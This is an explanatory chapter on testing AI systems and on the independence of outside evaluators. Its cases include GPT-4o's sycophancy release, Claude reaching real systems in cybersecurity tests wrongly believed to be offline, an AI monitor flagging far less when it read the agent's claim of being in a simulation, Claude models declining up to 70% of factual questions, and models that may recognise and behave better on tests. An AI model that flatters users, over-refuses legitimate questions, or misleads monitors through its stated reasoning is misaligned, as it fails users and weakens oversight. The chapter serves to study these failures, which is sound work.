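In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given that version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

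The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The main gap was that none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its written principles for its models already discouraged it. At the criteria checkpoint, someone could have gone through the principles one by one and asked which test covered each.

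The A/B test was also poorly suited to revealing the problem. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those same ratings to the model's training. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their approval encourages agreement, and a test based on approval then scores that agreement highly. Perkin-Elmer had made a similar mistake when it checked Hubble's mirror with the instrument that had guided the polishing.

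The release checkpoint was the last chance to stop the update. The testers couldn't name the fault, but a reviewer with authority to hold a release could have asked for a week to investigate. This is easier to see in hindsight, because experienced testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. OpenAI's account includes no figures on how often that happens. Still, the company concluded that it had made the wrong decision. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good.

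### Faults that appeared after release

In August and early September 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

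The first fault began on August 5 and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point, a drop that most test suites are too small to detect. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

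Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic's graders weren't sensitive enough to detect the failure, and its tests did not run continuously on the systems that served customers. At the evidence checkpoint, a reviewer could have asked whether the tests would detect a failure in one request out of a hundred, and whether they covered the live servers. A release checkpoint would have helped only if Anthropic had treated the routine server change as a release. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously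 on its live systems.

The shop could have the same problem if its payment provider changed its software overnight. The refund agent would be the same one that passed, but its refunds might start to fail. A few test refunds to the shop's own cards each day would reveal this sooner than customers' complaints.

### Test environments with an open connection

A test environment can also differ from what its users believe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected, and in some runs Claude reached real systems.

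Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July 2026. Anthropic's September assessment reports a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August. The evidence had been in its records for months. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs during the tests, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner.

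The first review used an AI agent to search about 141,000 runs. Anthropic later explained that this review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

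The assessment also shows how an agent's own account can mislead an AI monitor. In one run, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. A monitor that read this reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. But in another run, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it had caused harm. It makes sense to have AI monitors review a transcript both with and without the agent's explanations.

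Two gaps combined here. The environment did not match its description, and Anthropic had never tested how its models behave in a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. At the evidence checkpoint, someone could have caught the first gap by trying to open an outside website from a test machine. To catch the second, someone at the criteria checkpoint would have had to ask what the agent should do if its instructions were wrong about where it was.

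### What complaints leave out

Customers report some mistakes more often than others. Suppose the refund agent overpays 20 people a week and underpays another 20. If half of the underpaid customers complain but only one in 50 of the overpaid do, the shop will receive about ten complaints about underpayment each week and one about overpayment every two or three weeks. Judged by complaints alone, underpayment would look 25 times as common as overpayment, even though the agent makes both mistakes equally often.

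Some users don't report a problem because they don't know anything went wrong. A brother who receives the refund for his sister's scarf may assume the shop made a mistake in his favour. Anthropic also notes that feedback tends to concern severe problems and rarely explains the cause. Reading a random sample of real conversations corrects some of this bias, but reviewers get tired, and a transcript that ends when the ticket closes can't show what the bank did later.

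Privacy can also limit the sample. hamel.dev suggests first finding customers who agree to share their conversations, then working with experts who already have permission to see the data, and then removing sensitive details. It treats invented conversations as a last resort because they give limited evidence of how real people behave.

Even when complaints are sorted correctly, they arrive only after someone has had a problem. If one refund in 200 fails to arrive and one in ten of the people affected complains, an average of ten customers will have lost money by the time the first complaint comes in. A smaller release doesn't change that average, but it means fewer further failures while the shop investigates, and the $50 limit caps the cost of each one. The clerk's three-day check would probably find the first failure without a complaint.

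## Comparing the builder's results with an outside test

An outside organisation can find failures before customers do by running its own test of the agent and comparing the score with the builder's. A lower outside score may mean the builder missed something. It may also mean the outside organisation tested an older version, gave the agent less time or chose harder tasks.

### Working out where a gap comes from

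Suppose the shop reports that its agent passed 38 of 40 tasks, or 95%. A consumer group then writes 100 tasks of its own, and the agent passes 78. If the two success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the numbers of tasks are *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error of the gap is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.95 × 0.05/40 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) = 0.054.

The observed gap is 17 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of that, from about 6 to 28 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be much smaller than 17 points.

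The shop and the consumer group then remove the differences between their tests one at a time.

| What the consumer group changes | Passes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (its original test) | 78 |
| It tests the current version of the agent instead of last month's | 81 |
| It also allows ten turns per conversation instead of six | 85 |
| It regrades those last 100 attempts by the shop's criteria | 93 |

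Changing the version and the turn limit requires new runs, so some of the seven extra passes may be due to luck. How much each change seems to explain can also depend on the order of the changes, for example if only the newer version makes good use of a longer conversation.

Regrading uses the same runs, so chance doesn't affect the result. It changes the verdict on eight attempts, which anyone can read. In all eight, the agent refunded the buyer even though the item was a gift that someone else had returned. Chance and different tasks could easily produce the remaining gap of two percentage points, between 93% and 95%.

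The refunds manager must now read the eight transcripts and decide who should get the money. The consumer group's criteria could also be wrong, even though they come from outside. For example, if the group had failed the agent for refusing a refund 40 days after delivery, the group would have misread the policy.

### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Most rival models solved about 2%. On April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

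Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model use more compute on each problem. It may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. With sets of those sizes, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 22 points, so chance is not enough to explain it. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs and could not say how much each difference mattered.

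The model had changed as well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April was a different model from the December preview and had less computing available. ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets visual puzzles for AI, had tested both models on the same puzzles. The preview scored 76%, or 88% with more computing, while the released model scored 41% or 53%, depending on the setting.

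ARC Prize also had to decide how to handle missing answers. At its highest setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Counting the missing answers as failures would have given a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the model tended to be right on the puzzles it finished first.

Both FrontierMath scores counted correct answers to mathematics problems, so the gap between them doesn't obviously call the definition of success into question. Newer models have long since surpassed both scores. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

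Settings still matter for the newest models. Forlini reports that ARC Prize measured Astra at 99.9% on a later set of puzzles with a powerful harness and at 63% with the standard one. OpenAI also raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A buyer should ask whether a score was measured with the version and settings on sale.

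The outside test can contain errors too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12.

### The Epic sepsis model

The testers of o3 agreed on the goal but worked under different conditions, while the testers of the Epic sepsis model disagreed about what it was supposed to predict.

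Epic Systems sells medical records software, and in 2021 more than half of US hospitals and health systems were its customers. Its sepsis model, released in 2018, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. The model is a statistical formula rather than an agent. It reads the patient's electronic record several times an hour and produces a score from 0 to 100. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, sent an alert when the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

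Epic reported an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from patients without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on Michigan Medicine's records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

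Only about 12% of the alerts concerned patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one in 38 of those it flagged.

Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the Michigan result was 0.62 to 0.64. The hospital's choice of alert level can't explain it either, because the AUC compares patients' scores without using a cut-off.

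Differences between the patients probably explain part of the gap. Epic had developed the model on data from three other health care organisations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

But Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently.

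| | Epic | The 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Who had sepsis | Patients whose hospital billed for treating sepsis | Patients who met a US public health definition, or had a relevant diagnosis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure |
| When it began | When a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests | When the patient met those criteria |

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic built its model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Hospitals also bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who was ill.

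Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a warning would help most in those cases. If nobody recognised a case, the hospital would probably not have billed for it. Epic's definition would then have counted the patient as free of sepsis and a correct warning as a false alarm.

### Predictions that come too late

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The model's score jumps at 2:15 because antibiotic orders are one of its inputs. At 4 p.m., the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. If a test counts every prediction made before 4 p.m., the model gets credit for a warning almost two hours early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it and the patient was already receiving treatment.

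Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on the Epic model using 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. They then scored the model three times.

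| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same model, hospital and alert level. A developer who counted all the predictions could truthfully report 0.87, even though the model's score was no better than a guess for a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

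Leakage accounts for only part of the drop. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders. When they counted only the predictions made before treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The study covered a single medical centre, and an order is only a rough sign of what a doctor suspects.

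Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different ways and published evidence of better results for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's. Good evidence of that kind would matter more than an AUROC, because an alert is meant to change what happens to the patient. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when their hospital used the model.

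The shop could make the same mistake with a program that predicts which refunds will fail. If the program can read the clerk's notes, and the clerk writes "phoned the bank, looks like a rejection", the program will be very accurate from then on. To test whether it helps, the shop should count only the predictions made before the clerk phones the bank.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of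 suspecting sepsis, it was still 0.80 to 0.90. The typical correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the site.

The new version has not entirely replaced the first. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The new version still raises many false alarms. At an alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises that the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

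The close match between Epic's figures and the outsiders' is reassuring about the test conditions, but both relied on similar criteria. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the new version on a definition called Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues scored it with the same definition. In their version, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case in this study either, so the two sets of figures can match while both leave out such patients.

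### Who pays for the test

The best evidence on whether funding affects results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The evidence on reported harms was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

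Careless methods don't seem to be the reason, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at concealing who had received which treatment. The bias may come from choices that those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. An outsider who repeated such a study exactly would get the same favourable result.

A buyer can't use the review to work out how much to discount a supplier's reported score of 95%, because the ratios describe how often studies were favourable, not how far their measurements were too high. Companies may also sponsor studies of the products most likely to succeed. Clinical trials take years and involve patients, whereas an outsider with access to an AI agent can often repeat a test within days. The medical evidence is a good reason to ask who paid and who chose the comparison, but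 the size of the effect may be quite different for AI.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but some of these, which Epoch withheld. Epoch can therefore compare a model's scores on the two sets to check whether OpenAI's access to solutions affected the results.

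Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. If OpenAI's access had helped the model, the held-out scores should have been lower in both cases. But Epoch has held out only 20 of the hardest tier's 48 problems, so the comparison could easily miss a small advantage.

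### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), gives blind spots as one reason for the exercise. Companies do much of this testing privately, and no single team can think of every useful scenario.

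Anthropic's team used an AI agent to hold thousands of long, simulated conversations with the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. OpenAI's o3 generally did as well as Anthropic's models or better. The researchers saw sycophancy in models from both companies, including some that first questioned a simulated user's delusions and later encouraged them.

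OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 invent facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions and were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more facts.

Which behaviour is better depends on the success criteria. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 right, while another declines 10 and gets 50 of the other 90 right. The first gives 15 wrong answers and the second gives 40. A company that counted only invented facts would prefer the first model and might not notice that it gave far fewer right answers.

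Anthropic also tested for things OpenAI had not made a priority. OpenAI mentions the tests for whistleblowing and for bizarre or spiritual behaviour in long conversations. But it says it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found. For OpenAI, then, the exercise mainly confirmed known problems and extended the search for them to more situations. Two companies that build similar products and worry about similar dangers may share blind spots that neither can find in the other.

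Both companies warned against treating the scores as a ranking, because the tests suited some models better than others. Anthropic had built its harness for Claude, and the harness passed tool calls as ordinary text instead of in OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues thought these problems made the deception tests hard to interpret but did not much affect the findings on misuse and sycophancy.

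Some of OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem, because people had written the prompts by probing OpenAI's models for weaknesses, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. An attack refined against one model may miss another model's weak points, so a good score for Claude was partly to be expected. In another test, which measured resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes.

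Outsiders can examine a company's safeguards as well as its models. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents. Such work takes a lot of organising on both sides. Anthropic expected close collaborations with other developers to remain a small part of its testing, and suggested publishing tests so that anyone could run them. This takes less organising, but a developer can train a model on the published tests.

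## Choosing an outside evaluator who is free to disagree

An evaluator from another organisation may still test only what the builder thought of. If the shop gives a testing firm only its own 40 tasks and three pass conditions, the firm can confirm the score but is no more likely than an internal reviewer to find out about gift returns.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, lists three uses for outside evaluators: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Which of these a buyer gets depends on what the buyer and evaluator agree before the work starts. They need to settle who defines the harms, tasks and scoring, what access the evaluator has, who pays, who may publish, who may repeat the test, and what happens after a bad result.

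### AEF-1, a published set of minimum terms

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has set out terms of this kind in AEF-1, a standard and checklist titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded the Forum and chairs it. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to December 4, 2025. Evaluators who adopt the standard answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

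SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, helped to write the standard and describes how it applies each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Test a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, ask for another without safety filters, and state publicly if the access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Accept no funding that depends on the results, allow no developer to control the work, and disclose funding and other conflicts |
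| Autonomy | Choose the methods, and control the analysis and the writing of its public reports |
| Transparency | Publish which tests it ran, with what settings, on which version and for how long |
| Sensitive information | Withhold dangerous details and trade secrets, and state whether the omissions affect the conclusions |

The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally can examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to investigate unexpected results.

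### Who defines the harms, tasks and scoring

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides authority over a test's design into two levels. People with framework authority decide what counts as harm, which measures and automatic graders to use, and how to analyse the results. People with content authority contribute tasks, data or languages to a framework someone else has set. The paper separately covers infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, money and model access the test needs.

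Kenya's AI Safety Institute shows why the two levels matter. In July 2025 it took part in a joint test of AI agents by an international network of such institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. They also translated test data into Kiswahili and annotated it. But the lead ran Kenya's tasks, according to the published reports, and the scoring and analysis used the lead's instruments. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design, only Kenya's did not run models.

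The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice bad verdicts in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the graders. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the errors, and the records don't show whether Kenya chose its role. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the division, since Canada also has no record of running models in any of the network's three exercises.

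The researchers applied the same framework to 12 African evaluation projects. Where African teams designed the test but did not fully control the resources, their independence was partial at best. In the two projects with high independence, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, the teams controlled both the design and the resources. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

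The shop could easily repeat the Kenyan arrangement. Suppose a returns clerk from another retailer writes ten tasks about gifts, and the shop scores the agent on them with its existing grader, which checks the refund amount, the tone and whether the ticket was closed. The agent refunds the original buyer every time and passes all ten, because the grader doesn't check who gets the refund. To prevent this, the clerk has to write the pass conditions as well as the messages, and someone other than the builder has to check that the grader applies them.

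### Access, and enough time to use it

Limited time also pushes an evaluator towards the builder's criteria, because rerunning existing tests is quicker than designing new ones. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days, although AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work and ended up with four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

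More access would not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make results useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, also told NPR that results become less certain as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

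Mallen nevertheless thinks there is strong evidence that current AIs are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Access can therefore produce useful evidence, but only about what the test can measure.

Besides access to the office, the shop's evaluator needs permission to make the simulated bank reject refunds and to read the payment provider's records. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* also recommends reaching the system the same way its users do, in conditions that match real service. For the shop, that means sending messages through the ordinary customer chat, with the agent's usual tools and limits in place.

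### Who pays

Many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which assessments are paid.

Refusing fees reduces an evaluator's dependence on AI companies but doesn't remove it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and free use of products that would otherwise be expensive. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

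An evaluator's other business with a developer can affect its independence more than the evaluation fee does. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

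On September 18, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with AI companies, not to be owned or governed by them, and not to receive payment that depends on the findings. If Accenture's other work for Anthropic is significant, the arrangement fails the first condition.

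The shop could have the same problem if its evaluator also earned a commission for selling the refund agent to other retailers. The evaluator would lose money by adding a gift task that the agent fails, and could avoid that loss by accepting the shop's 40 tasks unchanged.

### Who may publish

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

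An evaluator can be free to disagree and still be unable to show readers all the grounds for its view. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. But McCandlish also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. The redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

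A published evaluation is more useful if it includes a short statement about what was left out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before it publishes, but does not let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. The Forum's signatories would also limit how long redaction can take.

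Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that a published report state, at minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings tested, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. A buyer who reads that the purpose was "to confirm the developer's reported score" knows not to expect the test to cover new situations.

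The agreement should also commit the shop to disclosing every review it commissions. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 85% and the release threshold is 90%. An honest firm that tests 40 randomly chosen tasks has about a 26% chance of seeing the 36 or more passes needed to meet the threshold. If the shop hires three such firms and shows buyers only the best result, the chance that buyers see a misleading pass rises to 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%, even though every firm did honest work.

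### Who may repeat the test

An outside result applies to only one version of the agent. If the shop then changes the agent's instructions or payment tool, someone has to run the test again, and an evaluator without a right to return can do so only if the shop agrees. Adan and colleagues found this weakness in all 12 African projects, which ran on grants, free credits or other temporary resources. None documented access to models before release, so their evidence came after the developers had made their decisions.

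Repeating a test also raises the problem of keeping it secret. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary scores and adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help testers find out whether a task has leaked.

This secrecy prevents other people from checking the tasks for mistakes. The last section described a test in which an outside organisation itself had to correct 42% of the problems. The shop's evaluator could give the hidden tasks to a second reviewer, who would check them for mistakes and could rerun them if the shop disputed the result.

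If an evaluator has no right to come back and test again, its findings can become part of the builder's own test suite. The shop could fix the eight failures in the report, add those eight tasks to its tests, and announce that the agent now passes an independent review. Only new tasks would show whether the shop had fixed gift returns in general or just those eight conversations.

### After a bad result

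Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle in which a company tests, fixes and tests again before deciding on a release. This process fails if the company can ignore the findings or replace the evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms.

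The Forum's signatories therefore ask for prompt and unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that assures evaluators that an unflattering report won't end their income.

A small company can write simpler versions of these terms. The shop pays the full fee whatever the result, and its director and engineers receive the report on the same day. They also agree beforehand which failures will delay the release and how many days the engineers have to answer each finding in writing. If they leave these decisions until the report arrives, the engineers can argue that gift returns were never part of the agent's job, and the agent will again be judged by its builders' criteria.

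### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is a persistent critic of the Forum's claim to independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) traces links between the Forum's 12 member organisations, AI companies, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move among all three kinds of organisation. Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an oil industry evaluator with similar backers.

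Bak-Coleman's argument is about trust. Bak-Coleman says the point concerns the structure rather than individual intentions, and does not show that any donor changed a finding. But the argument applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

People involved in the project then contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1 as the Forum's guidelines on independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, December 2026) objects to several of the standard's provisions.

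**Past and future jobs.** One checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and that METR answered no to this question. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show this.

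The question's wording supports the objection, but AEF-1 also has a general condition that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer surely falls under it. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a link to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed them even though the specific question did not require it. A general condition works only if the evaluator thinks of the conflict, and a checklist should help with that. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and the Forum could add a similar period and a question about job offers.

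**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 bars the company whose system is under test from having "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but the clause doesn't bar a rival from having such control. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. This objection is also right about the clause, although section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. An investment doesn't prove control, and it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any.

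**Dependence on future access.** An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited to test the next model. The ban on control doesn't prevent this, since the company need not give any instruction. The evaluator can disclose the incentive, as METR does in its statement about cordial relationships, but readers still can't tell how much it affected the report. Bak-Coleman's objection is strongest here, because no checklist wording can remove the dependence. A contract that fixes the next two or three tests in advance would reduce it, as would a law requiring access.

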